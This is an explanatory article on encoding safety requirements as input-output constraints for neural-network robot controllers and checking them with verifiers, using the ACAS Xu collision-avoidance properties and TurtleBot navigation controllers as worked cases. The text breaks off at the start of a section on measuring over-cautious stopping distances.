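# Encoding safety requirements as input-output constraints for learned robot controllers

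## What an input-output safety constraint is and how it is checked

A learned robot controller is a neural network that turns sensor readings into actions. Engineers train it, often by reinforcement learning (trial and error under a numerical reward), instead of writing its rules by hand. The trained network consists of thousands or millions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them what the robot will do in front of a wall. Testing helps, but distance readings are real numbers, so even a million simulated runs skip almost all the readings the robot could meet. An input-output constraint is an implication: if the readings lie in given ranges, the action must satisfy a given condition. It therefore covers every reading in those ranges. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the constraint holds for all of them or to find one that violates it.

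At each time step, the controller N (called a policy in reinforcement learning) receives a vector of numbers x, the observation. For a small wheeled robot, x might hold a few distances from a lidar (a laser range finder) and the direction of the goal. If the robot chooses among separate actions such as forward, left and right, the output N(x) contains one score per action, and the robot executes the action with the highest score (the ACAS Xu aircraft networks use the lowest). If the robot takes continuous commands, N(x) is the command itself, such as a speed.

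A constraint consists of a precondition on the observation and a postcondition on the output. The precondition is usually a box, meaning a lower and an upper bound on each input separately: B = [l₁, u₁] × … × [lₙ, uₙ]. The general form is then:

> for all x in B, N(x) satisfies the postcondition.

One example is the rule "if the obstacle ahead is at most 0.2 metres away, the speed must not exceed 0.15 metres per second". Its box has a narrow interval for the distance ahead and, for every other input, the range the engineer expects the robot to meet. All the intervals are on the scale used in training (engineers call this rescaling normalisation).

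A box cannot express a relationship between two inputs, so a box over a row of lidar beams also contains combinations of distances that no real room would produce, and a violation there still counts. When the region of interest is not a box, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one of the leading verifiers, encloses the region in a box and moves the region's shape into the formula. "If the state is inside the region, the output is safe" becomes "the state is outside the region, or the output is safe", and the verifier checks that over the whole enclosing box.

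### Asking for a counterexample

No program can run the network on every point of a box, but a verifier can search the box for a counterexample, an x in B for which N(x) breaks the postcondition. If the search covers the whole box and finds none, this proves the constraint. The engineer therefore gives the verifier the negation of the constraint, which states that a counterexample exists. The verifier answers in the terms used by logic solvers. SAT (satisfiable) means that a counterexample exists and the constraint is false, while UNSAT means that none exists and the constraint holds throughout the box. SAT is easy to mistake for a good result because it refers to the negation rather than to the constraint itself.

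A SAT answer also requires less trust than an UNSAT one, because it comes with the observation that triggers the violation, and anyone can check it by running the network once. An UNSAT answer usually comes with no such evidence. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on this year's contest between verifiers, lists UNSAT proofs from every solver as a longer-term goal. A third answer, "unknown", means that the verifier ran out of time or its method was too weak to decide.

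When a controller scores actions, the negation of a constraint is often simpler than the constraint itself. "Forward must not have the highest score" requires either left or right to beat forward. Its negation is a list of inequalities that must all hold, with forward scoring at least as high as left and at least as high as right. Whoever writes the constraint must also decide how to treat ties. Here, an observation on which forward and left share the top score is a counterexample, whatever the robot's software does with ties.

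### A network small enough to check by hand

*Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes (Bollig, 2026), defines a network as a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a fixed vector and applies an activation function. The usual activation function in this field is ReLU, where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU is active when it returns its input and inactive when it returns 0.

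Consider a controller with one input, the distance d to an obstacle, and one output, a speed:

> output = ReLU(d) − ReLU(d − 0.1)

The precondition is that d lies in [0, 0.2]. The postcondition is that the output is at most 0.15.

The method that requires the least computation is interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network one operation at a time. ReLU(d) lies in [0, 0.2]. The quantity d − 0.1 lies in [−0.1, 0.1], so its ReLU lies in [0, 0.1]. Subtracting the second range from the first gives [0 − 0.1, 0.2 − 0], or [−0.1, 0.2]. This bound is correct, but it does not prove the constraint because 0.2 is more than 0.15. It does not give a counterexample either, because interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent. An output of 0.2 would need d = 0.2 in the first term and d ≤ 0.1 in the second, and no single distance satisfies both.

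Fixing which ReLUs are active makes the network linear in each case, so its extremes are easy to find. The first ReLU outputs d everywhere in the box, since d is never negative. The second is inactive for d up to 0.1, where the network's output is d and runs from 0 to 0.1. For d above 0.1 it is active, and the output is d − (d − 0.1) = 0.1. Together the two cases give the true range, [0, 0.1]. The constraint holds with 0.05 to spare, and the answer to the query is UNSAT.

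Splitting a problem into cases like this is called branching. One can branch on the state of a ReLU, as above, or divide the input box into smaller boxes. With the box divided into three, even plain interval arithmetic can prove the constraint here, which it could not do on the whole box. The upper bound is 0.1 on [0, 0.1], 0.15 on [0.1, 0.15], and 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 on [0.15, 0.2]. The last two bounds equal the limit, so they leave no margin.

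Modern verifiers work between these extremes by enclosing each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. If its input z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the upper line is the chord u(z − l)/(u − l), and the lower line is αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example, only the second ReLU needs lines, and the output is then at most d − α(d − 0.1), whose largest value in the box is 0.2 − 0.1α. This bound is 0.2 with α = 0, which is no better than intervals; 0.15 with α = 0.5, which is just enough to prove the constraint; and 0.1 with α = 1, which is exact without any branching. The slope affects the bound this much even with two ReLUs, and α,β-CROWN, the verifier in the tutorial, tunes its slopes by gradient ascent.

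As Li and colleagues describe it, checking typically starts with a gradient-based search for a violation, which starts from many points in the box and moves each towards breaking the constraint. If the search fails, the verifier computes one set of line bounds for the whole box. If those are inconclusive, it cuts the box into pieces, bounds each piece, discards the pieces it has proved and cuts the rest again. This loop is called branch-and-bound, and it ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. A graphics card can process tens of thousands of pieces at the same time.

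### Why the problem is hard, and which answers to trust

In principle, the check can always reach an answer. Bollig writes each ReLU with input z and output y as a choice between two linear cases: z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z. The whole network then becomes one formula of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", which an algorithm can always decide. The difficulty is the number of cases, since a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive units. Verification works in practice because most units keep the same state throughout a small input box, but they are not guaranteed to do so.

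Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check by running the network once, but a fast method of finding one in every case would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. The standard proof encodes a known hard problem, such as 3-SAT, in a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause in a list true, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 when that clause fails and 0 when it holds. Inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so a second expression, x − ReLU(2x − 1), excludes them because it is zero only at the two ends of that range. Any input in [0, 1]ⁿ that makes all these terms zero solves the 3-SAT problem, so a verifier that could quickly find such an input for every network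 could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built one of the competition's benchmarks on this idea, with 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable formulas of 2 to 100 variables. Four tools got all 100 right. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and these random formulas were evidently easier than that.

A sound verifier never reports that a constraint holds when it does not. A complete verifier reaches a definite answer on every instance if it has enough time. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the competition, searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never branches, so it is sound but incomplete by design. On the 186 ACAS Xu instances, it proved 54, refuted 38 and left the other 94 undecided. SobolBox samples the network, estimates the range of outputs from the samples and reports UNSAT, meaning that no violation exists, if the estimate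 looks safe. Its developer describes this method as unsound. None of its ACAS Xu answers were penalized, but two of its answers on a set of 21 image-generation instances were.

Bugs can also make a theoretically sound verifier give wrong answers. The judges marked 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. They can only catch a false UNSAT if they already know the right answer or someone produces a counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances on two small vision transformers (networks built for images), while the next best tool reported 123. All 200 counted toward ACT's score because no tool found a counterexample to any of them.

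### What the tools accept and how large a network they can handle

The common language for these queries is VNN-LIB, a text format. The network itself sits in a separate file, in the exchange format ONNX. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out the current version. After an opening line with the version number, the toy example reads roughly as follows:

```
(declare-network N
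  (declare-input X float32 [1])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 0.2)))
(assert (> Y[0] 0.15))
```

The last line is the negated postcondition. Verifiers routinely handle linear inequalities over inputs and outputs, combined with "and" and "or". Version 2.0 also covers nonlinear operations and properties of several networks at once. Under version 1.0, people worked around gaps like these by changing the network. For example, an aircraft-taxiing benchmark needed a condition involving both inputs and outputs, so its network has an added connection that copies the inputs into the output.

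Version 1.0 had no way to state what kind of numbers a query was about. Many verifiers reason about real numbers, while the robot computes with rounded ones, so a constraint that holds by a tiny margin in real arithmetic can fail on the machine, or the reverse. The 2026 competition fully accepted a counterexample only if its input satisfied the precondition exactly and its output, recomputed by a reference program, broke the postcondition exactly. If the output missed by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the answer could not count against a rival that had reported UNSAT. On 50 nonlinear instances about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN answered everything, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while two other tools found 17 counterexamples each. At least one instance therefore had both a reported proof and a reported counterexample, yet no tool was penalized, probably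 because of the tolerance rule. People writing constraints can reduce the risk of such disagreements by leaving a margin in the bound.

The competition's networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced this verifier in two months with an AI coding assistant. The table shows how α,β-CROWN performed on some of the benchmarks.

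| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a flying robot's controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 |
| ACAS Xu aircraft advisories | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 60 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 18 |

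Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network here caused no difficulty, while the tool failed on more than a third of the instances for a transformer a thousand times smaller, although the transformer team had removed the easy instances beforehand. Difficulty depends on how many units remain undecided over the box, so the size of the box, the type of layers and the way the network was trained all matter. Tools can handle controllers with a handful of inputs, and nine different tools solved every instance for the taxiing controller. Camera inputs are harder because a box over thousands of pixels has thousands of dimensions to split.

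### One step or many, and three uses for a constraint

All of this is open-loop verification, which checks what the network computes from one observation without modeling what happens next. A proof that the speed stays below 0.15 near an obstacle does not establish that the robot never touches the obstacle, because that depends on how far the robot travels before the next reading and how quickly it can stop. Closed-loop verification adds a model f of the robot and its surroundings, so that the next state is f(x, N(x)), and follows whole sets of states forward in time. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes temporal logics for stating requirements of this kind. These add operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, whereas an input-output constraint does not refer to time. If f can be written as part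 of the network, a single-step check can support a claim about all later steps, provided the constraint has the right form. One source of such constraints is a control envelope, a rule for allowed actions that is backed by a proof about the physics. The 275-parameter benchmark in the table similarly builds a flying robot's motion into the network and checks conditions for stability. No tool outside the top two solved more than nine of its 80 instances. The benchmark's motion model is a small trained network that approximates the real equations, so the proofs are about the approximation.

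Engineers use an input-output constraint both after and during training. After training, the verifier returns a proof that the controller satisfies the constraint or a counterexample. During training, the training program can measure how much the controller breaks the postcondition on observations from the box and add that amount as a penalty, or it can add earlier counterexamples to the training data. It can also penalise the verifier's bound. Li and colleagues point out that the line-bound calculation is differentiable, so the usual training method can reduce the bound directly and produce a controller that is easier to verify. A penalty doesn't prove that the controller satisfies the constraint, so the finished network still needs to be checked.

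The constraint can also be enforced while the robot runs, using a component called a shield. The shield checks each observation and the action the controller proposes, and replaces the action if it breaks the constraint. This takes no solver, because each check involves only one observation and the postcondition is a simple comparison. A shield therefore works for networks far too large to verify. However, it needs a replacement action that is safe in that situation, and it enforces the constraint exactly as written, including any mistake in the numbers.

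## Aircraft collision avoidance: the ACAS Xu properties

The most widely used input-output constraints come from ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. An early design stored its advice in a lookup table of about two gigabytes, and engineers then trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. The networks are easier to carry on board but harder to certify. Earlier certification work relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verifier for networks of this size and used it to check ten properties of the 45 networks.

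Before Reluplex, dedicated verifiers had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units, whereas each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, and branches on a ReLU only when necessary. In a trial of eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, four general-purpose logic solvers each solved at most two. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, and Reluplex solved all eight, each in at most 93 seconds.

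### Five inputs and five advisories

Each network receives five numbers about two aircraft: the ownship, which gets the advice, and the intruder. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) took the operating ranges below from the networks' training ranges.

| Input | Meaning | Unit | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance between the aircraft | feet | 0 to 60,760 |
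| θ | direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians | −π to π |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians | −π to π |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | feet per second | 100 to 1,200 |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | feet per second | 0 to 1,200 |

Angles are measured counterclockwise, so the intruder is on the left when θ is positive. If ψ is near π or −π, the aircraft are flying in nearly opposite directions.

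The system chooses which network to use based on two more quantities. The previous advisory has five possible values, and τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, has nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. For example, the system uses N₂,₃ when the previous advisory was "weak left" and τ is 5 seconds.

The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. The system chooses the option with the lowest score, so in these properties "minimal" means best and "maximal" means worst.

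### Two of the properties in full

The property φ1 concerns a distant, much slower intruder. In English, if the intruder is far away and much slower than the ownship, the score for clear of conflict stays below a fixed threshold. In numbers:

- precondition: ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145, v_int ≤ 60
- postcondition: the score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500

The property φ3 concerns a head-on encounter. If the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship, clear of conflict does not get the lowest score. In numbers:

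- precondition: 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960
- postcondition: the score for clear of conflict is not the minimal score

Katz and colleagues do not justify any of these numbers, whether by physics or by the design of the system, but the operating ranges suggest where some of them came from. Every limit that φ1 leaves open is set by the operating range, so its box is a corner of that range. Its two speed intervals are exactly the top 5% of the ownship's range and the bottom 5% of the intruder's, and both speed intervals in φ3 are exactly the top 20%. The distance of 55,947.691 feet has no plausible physical reason and is probably a round number on the scale used in training, converted back into feet. The threshold of 1,500 is a score without a unit, and there is nothing to compare it with.

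The angles in φ3 define "directly ahead" as within 3.4 degrees of the nose and "towards" as within 2.4 degrees of exactly opposite headings. It is less clear why the first limit is 3.4 degrees rather than 5, or why the rule stops applying below 1,500 feet, where the intruder is even closer.

The people who chose the numbers probably knew the system well. According to Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, the engineers who designed the collision avoidance software formulated the properties (the paper counts nine, not ten). Guy Katz is an author of both this paper and *Reluplex*. *Reluplex* does give the general aims: the networks should not advise unnecessary turns, give stray advisories inside a region where the advice ought to be uniform, or advise strong turns when τ is high. These aims concern whether the networks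 give the advice their designers expect, not whether that advice prevents collisions.

### The results in 2017 and now

The table lists all ten properties. The times are totals over the networks tested in 2017, excluding runs that timed out. Ladner and colleagues list their 2026 results only by instance number, so the last column assumes that the instances are ordered by property and then by network, as they appear to be.

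| Property | 2017 result | 2017 time | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1: distant, much slower intruder; clear of conflict scores at most 1,500 | held on 41 networks, 4 timeouts | 110 hours | holds on all 45 |
| φ2: same situation; clear of conflict is not the worst | held on 1, failed on 35 | 23 hours | fails on 39 of 45 |
| φ3: intruder ahead and closing; clear of conflict is not the best | held on 42 | 8 hours | fails on 3 of 45 |
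| φ4: intruder ahead, same heading but slower; clear of conflict is not the best | held on 42 | 3.5 hours | fails on 3 of 45 |
| φ5: intruder near, approaching from the left; strong right | held on 1 | 5 hours | holds |
| φ6: intruder far enough away; clear of conflict | held on 1 | 50 hours | holds |
| φ7: large vertical separation; no strong turn | timeout on 1 | – | fails |
| φ8: large vertical separation, previously weak left; clear of conflict or weak left | failed on 1 | 11 hours | fails |
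| φ9: intruder nearby, previously weak right; strong left | held on 1 | 28 hours | holds |
| φ10: intruder far away; clear of conflict | held on 1 | 5.5 hours | holds |

The two failures in 2017 led to opposite conclusions. The counterexample to φ8 was an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of this, and Katz and colleagues said retraining would fix it. For φ2, they decided the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away.

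A bias towards "weak left" explains why that advisory ranks first, but not why clear of conflict ranks last, behind even a strong right turn. Only the last-place ranking violates φ2. The violation has no direct effect on the flight because the aircraft follows only the advisory with the best (lowest) score. φ1 limits the clear-of-conflict score but does not guarantee that advisory, since a turn could score lower.

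A counterexample also does not show how common violations are. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) bounds the violation rate, the share of the box on which a network breaks the postcondition. For φ2 on N₂,₇, the rate is at least 2.35%.

Current tools solve the benchmark easily. In 2026, three of them solved all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds each, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. PyRAT, which came third in the contest, proved φ1 in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds per network. Reluplex averaged 2.7 hours on the 41 networks it finished, although newer hardware accounts for part of the difference. Reluplex could not solve φ7, but a counterexample was known by 2021, when *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) reported one. One newer benchmark in the contest rewrites older networks, including some from ACAS Xu, so that they compute the same function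 but leave more ReLUs undecided. Its creators argue that many existing instances are now either too easy or still too hard to distinguish modern verifiers.

The 2026 results disagree with the original results only on φ2. Katz and colleagues reported that the property failed on 35 of the 36 networks they tested, but the 2026 results show failures on 34 of them. Several tools proved the property on the other two networks, so one of the original 35 failures may have been a numerical error or a miscount.

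Most of the 47 counterexamples are therefore violations of φ2, which the original team had already decided to tolerate. Six more are violations of φ3 and φ4 on the three networks that the 2017 tests left out: N₁,₇, N₁,₈ and N₁,₉. *Reluplex* does not explain the omission. The reason is probably that these networks serve situations in which the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another 60 seconds, so "clear of conflict" may well be the right advice. Computing time is a less likely reason, since *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) lists a Reluplex run that found the violation of φ3 on N₁,₇ in about two seconds.

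### A required turn that need not avoid the intruder

The postcondition of φ3 excludes one advisory and accepts the other four, so a network can satisfy it by advising any turn, left or right, weak or strong, even one that brings the ownship closer to the intruder's path. φ5 and φ9 are stricter because each requires a specific turn, but they too constrain only the advisory at a single moment, not the path the aircraft takes afterwards.

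φ3 has little to do with avoiding a collision. The aircraft in its box approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and are at most 1,800 feet apart, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by about 22 feet. Without a turn, the aircraft would pass within roughly 150 feet of each other. Bak and Tran use the usual definition of a near mid-air collision, which is a horizontal distance below 500 feet with no vertical separation. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, every observation in the box therefore leads to a near mid-air collision, whichever advisory the network gives. A few feet of sideways movement might still determine whether the aircraft touch, but φ3 does not require the turn to be in the helpful direction.

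If the aircraft are at different altitudes, the turn may be unnecessary. In 32 of the 42 networks on which φ3 holds, τ is at least five seconds, and by then the aircraft have long passed each other. The precondition cannot constrain τ because τ is not an input to any network, so an engineer has to account for it by choosing which networks the property applies to.

Two other properties have similar problems. φ5 applies at distances of 250 to 400 feet with τ at zero, so by the same definition the near mid-air collision has already happened. As described in English, φ6 requires "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is far enough away, but its input box limits the proof to intruders at least 40 degrees off the nose whose heading is within 0.3 degrees of exactly opposite.

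### Collisions in the closed loop

Bak and Tran made the main published criticism of these properties as a specification. They cite φ3 as an example of an open-loop property, which cannot prove the system safe on its own. To check the closed loop, they connected the original networks to a model of two aircraft. They assumed conditions favorable to the system, with perfect sensors, an ownship that follows each advisory exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

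The method works backwards from near mid-air collisions. It divides these unsafe states into about 1.27 million groups and, for each, computes where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. It then runs the networks to find which of those positions would have produced the advisory that leads to the collision, and repeats the process until it reaches an encounter that starts outside the system's range. To keep the number of network runs finite, it rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so any collision it finds must be replayed on the original networks without rounding.

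The search usually found a confirmed collision in less than a minute. In one collision, a slow ownship received a turn advisory as soon as the intruder came into range, but could not get out of the way in time. In a more worrying case, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the network turned it back. A third encounter lasted 159 seconds and ended in a collision shortly after the advisory switched from weak left to strong right. At the time of the switch, θ had jumped from −π to π, which both represent the direction directly behind the ownship. Bak and Tran suspect this jump caused the collision.

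Random testing would probably have missed some of these cases. Batches of 1.5 million simulations averaged 17 collisions each when the aircraft were at the same altitude, and 0.07 when the altitude difference was shrinking. The safety proofs cover only a version of the system that rounds its inputs, and only limited speeds. One proof covers ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, and another covers a single pair of speeds, 200 for the ownship and 185 for the intruder. With the ownship at 964 feet per second, the original networks failed again.

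*Reluplex* left open whether following the networks' advice avoids collisions. To check this, Katz and colleagues proposed combining their method with an earlier analysis of a table-based controller, which identified regions where no collision can occur. The system's original evaluation compared the risk of collision with and without the system, which is a lower standard than a guarantee. That standard is reasonable because, as Bak and Tran acknowledge, no advice can protect an aircraft from a faster intruder that is trying to hit it. But the intruder in Bak and Tran's collisions only flies straight, and a system can lower the average risk while still causing collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

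The ten properties are still used to test verifiers, including in a contest that Stanley Bak helps organise. It matters little for that purpose whether 1,500 feet was the right bound. An engineer who copies the form of these properties for a real robot has to justify the bound and show that the required action helps.

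## A TurtleBot that must not drive into an obstacle

Both of these tasks are easier for a slow robot that moves in fixed steps. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) checked hundreds of controllers for the TurtleBot 3, a small, fairly cheap wheeled robot that many research groups use. Each forward step covers 5 cm, so simple addition gives the distance at which a step becomes dangerous. Instead of moving forward, the robot can turn on the spot, which cannot cause a collision. As far as the team knew, nobody had previously used off-the-shelf verifiers to find faults in robot controllers that other methods miss.

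In this task, called mapless navigation, the robot must reach a target without a map, using only its own sensors and the target's relative position. The controller receives nine numbers. Seven are distances measured by lidar rays, which are spaced 30 degrees apart across the half-circle in front of the robot and reach at most one metre. The other two are the direction of the target and the distance to it. The network has two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs each and outputs three scores, for FORWARD, LEFT and RIGHT. FORWARD moves the robot 5 cm, while LEFT and RIGHT turn it 30 degrees in place. The network has 483 parameters, far fewer than even the small ACAS Xu networks.

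In training, the reward for each step was three times the distance gained towards the target, minus 0.001. Arriving added 1 point and a collision subtracted 1. The reward included no penalty for coming close to an obstacle and only a very small one for wasting time. A thousand steps of turning on the spot lost about as many points as one collision.

### The forward-collision constraint

In English, the constraint is that the robot must not move forward if the next step would hit an obstacle straight ahead and the robot still has somewhere else to go. Amir and colleagues call a violation of this rule a FORWARD COLLISION. With lidar readings in metres, the precondition is:

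| Input | Interval | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Centre ray | 0.135 to 0.185 | the obstacle is within one step |
| Each of the other six rays | 0.2 to 1 | the robot has room on both sides |
| Direction of the target | full range | the target may lie anywhere |
| Distance to the target | bounded from below | the robot has not arrived yet |

The postcondition is that FORWARD does not have the highest score.

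Amir and colleagues say they found the threshold of 185 mm, but they don't derive it. It equals the sum of two other figures they give, the smallest lidar reading on this robot (135 mm) and the length of one step (50 mm). If an obstacle is 185 mm away or less, one step toward it reduces the distance to the minimum reading or below, which presumably means the robot touches the obstacle or comes very close. Unlike the bounds in the ACAS Xu properties, this threshold follows from the robot's dimensions, so an engineer can recalculate it for a different robot. It doesn't allow for wheel slip or lidar error, so a cautious engineer would add a few millimetres. A robot that drives at varying speeds would also need a term for braking.

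The verifier's query counts an observation as a violation only if FORWARD outscores both LEFT and RIGHT by a small margin, called slack. The margin excludes counterexamples in which the scores are so close that a rounding error could decide which is highest. It also weakens the result slightly, because an UNSAT answer proves only that FORWARD never leads by the full margin. A robot that takes the highest-scoring action would still drive forward if FORWARD led by less. A stricter query would reverse the margin, so that observations where FORWARD falls just short of the highest score also count as violations.

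Two more constraints, LEFT COLLISION and RIGHT COLLISION, have the same form. In these, the obstacle is on the ray 30 degrees left or right of centre, and the robot's body is too wide to get past it.

### Most head-on walls fall outside the box

The lower bound of 0.2 on the other rays makes every counterexample a clear mistake, because the robot could have turned instead of driving into the obstacle. If a side ray reads 0.2, the robot can turn that way, take one step and still have 150 mm in front of it, which is more than the 135 mm minimum.

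But the bound also excludes some ordinary situations from the box. Suppose the robot squarely faces a flat wall at distance d. The two rays next to the centre ray meet the wall at an angle, so they read d / cos 30°, or about 1.15d. They reach 0.2 m only if d is at least 0.173 m. The box therefore includes a head-on wall between 173 and 185 mm away, but not one between 135 and 173 mm, where a forward step is even more clearly wrong. The other two collision constraints don't cover these closer walls because they apply only when the centre ray is clear.

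A controller could thus satisfy all three constraints and still drive into a wall. From 200 mm away, one step forward brings the robot safely to 150 mm. There, the neighbouring rays read about 173 mm, so none of the three preconditions holds, and the constraints allow the next step, which hits the wall. A network that turns away at 180 mm will probably also turn away at 150 mm, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

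Letting the other six rays take any value would close the gap. The larger box would include places where the robot has obstacles on every side, but turning on the spot is harmless there too. However, some counterexamples would then come from dead ends, where no action leads anywhere useful.

### Constraints over two steps and twelve steps

A controller that never moves forward satisfies every collision constraint, so Amir and colleagues also wanted to check that the robot makes progress towards its target. Without a map, they had no good way to specify this, so they used a narrower requirement that the robot must not turn on the spot forever, either back and forth or in circles.

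This takes several runs of the network in one query, with the readings at each step tied to those of the step before. The tie is simple because the robot turns by exactly the angle between two rays. Number the rays 1 to 7 from left to right, so that ray 4 points straight ahead. After a left turn, the direction that ray 3 used to measure lies straight ahead, and every other reading moves over by one place in the same way:

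> x′ᵢ = xᵢ₋₁ for i = 2, …, 7

Only x′₁ is new, because it points in a direction the robot could not see before. The target's relative direction changes by 30 degrees, and its distance stays the same.

For an ALTERNATING LOOP, the verifier looks for an observation on which the controller chooses LEFT, and then RIGHT on the shifted observation. The second turn undoes the first and restores the robot's original readings. Because the controller is deterministic, it repeats the same two choices forever. The shift reduces the number of separate lidar readings across the two runs of the network from 14 to 8.

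The other two constraints, LEFT CYCLE and RIGHT CYCLE, concern full circles. Twelve turns of 30 degrees bring the robot back to its original heading, so each query contains twelve copies of the network, all constrained to output the same turn. Each copy receives lidar readings from seven neighbouring directions, but there are only twelve directions in total, so the query needs 12 readings instead of 84. However, it has 384 ReLUs, more than an ACAS Xu network has. The queries also exclude situations in which obstacles block the robot on all sides, because the controller would not be at fault for turning forever there.

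The shift is a small model of the robot's motion, which makes these constraints a limited kind of closed-loop verification. It works only for turns that match the sensors. After a turn of 20 degrees, the new readings would not line up with the old ones. A forward step changes all seven distances by amounts that depend on the shapes of the obstacles, which the robot cannot see. Anyone who wants to verify a robot over several steps therefore gains a lot by choosing a matching turning angle before training.

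A loop also lasts forever only if the readings repeat exactly. In one of the team's simulations, a robot was stuck alternating between left and right turns, and adding an obstacle 30 degrees to its left changed the input enough for it to break out and reach the target. On a real floor, a slightly inaccurate turn or a noisy reading might have the same effect. So a counterexample to a loop constraint is good evidence of a weakness in the controller, but weaker evidence that a physical robot would stay stuck.

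### 780 controllers and two survivors

The team trained controllers with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms: DDQN, which learns how valuable each action is; Reinforce, which adjusts the choice of actions directly; and PPO, which combines the two approaches. They ran each algorithm with 52 random seeds and kept five snapshots from different points in each run, for a total of 780 controllers. All of them had a success rate of at least 96% in training, so there was little reason to prefer one over another by this usual measure.

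In verification, 752 of the 780 controllers broke at least one of the three collision constraints. Most of the remaining 28 had a loop, and only two controllers, both trained with PPO, passed all six checks.

| | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers | 260 | 260 | 260 |
| Broke a collision constraint | 260 | 256 | 236 |
| Had an alternating loop | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Full-circle queries with a loop, out of those answered | 44.8% | 30.7% | 12.4% |

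PPO did best on collisions and full circles, but Reinforce did better on alternating loops, so the ranking of the algorithms depends on the constraint. More training did not reliably help. In some families of five snapshots, an earlier snapshot satisfied a full-circle constraint that a later one violated.

The collision queries usually took seconds and the two-step queries minutes, while the twelve-step, full-circle queries often took hours. With a limit of 12 hours per query, 9.6% of all queries timed out. All of these were full-circle queries, roughly 29% of which timed out.

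A success rate of 96% and a failure rate of 96% are compatible because they measure different things. The success rate is the share of training episodes in which the robot arrives, in arenas the simulator generates. A verification check fails if even one observation anywhere in the box leads to a bad output. A failed check is a good reason to reject a controller when a better one is available, but it doesn't estimate how often the robot would crash.

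The team also tried gradient attacks, which take less computation and which verifiers typically run before they compute any bounds. On the 2,340 collision queries (three for each controller), the attacks found 1,421 violations and the verifier found 2,126, so the attacks missed a third of them. An engineer who relied on the attacks alone might have taken the remaining 919 queries as passes, although only 214 of them were.

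Amir and colleagues then ran controllers on a physical TurtleBot. A short video by the team shows controllers that the verifier had rejected misbehaving on the robot. The trials confirm that at least some faults found in verification also occur on hardware, which is more than most verification papers can show. The paper describes the trials only in general terms and gives no counts, so it doesn't establish how many of the faults do.

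### Measuring excessive caution

The two surviving controllers differ a lot in how close they will go to an obstacle. To measure this, the team reversed the collision query. They set the lidar intervals so that moving forward was safe and checked whether the controller could output FORWARD at all, which made SAT the desired result. They then ran a binary search on the bound for the centre ray, from 0.18 metres to 1 metre with a precision of 1 cm, to find the shortest distance to an obstacle ahead at which the controller would still advance.

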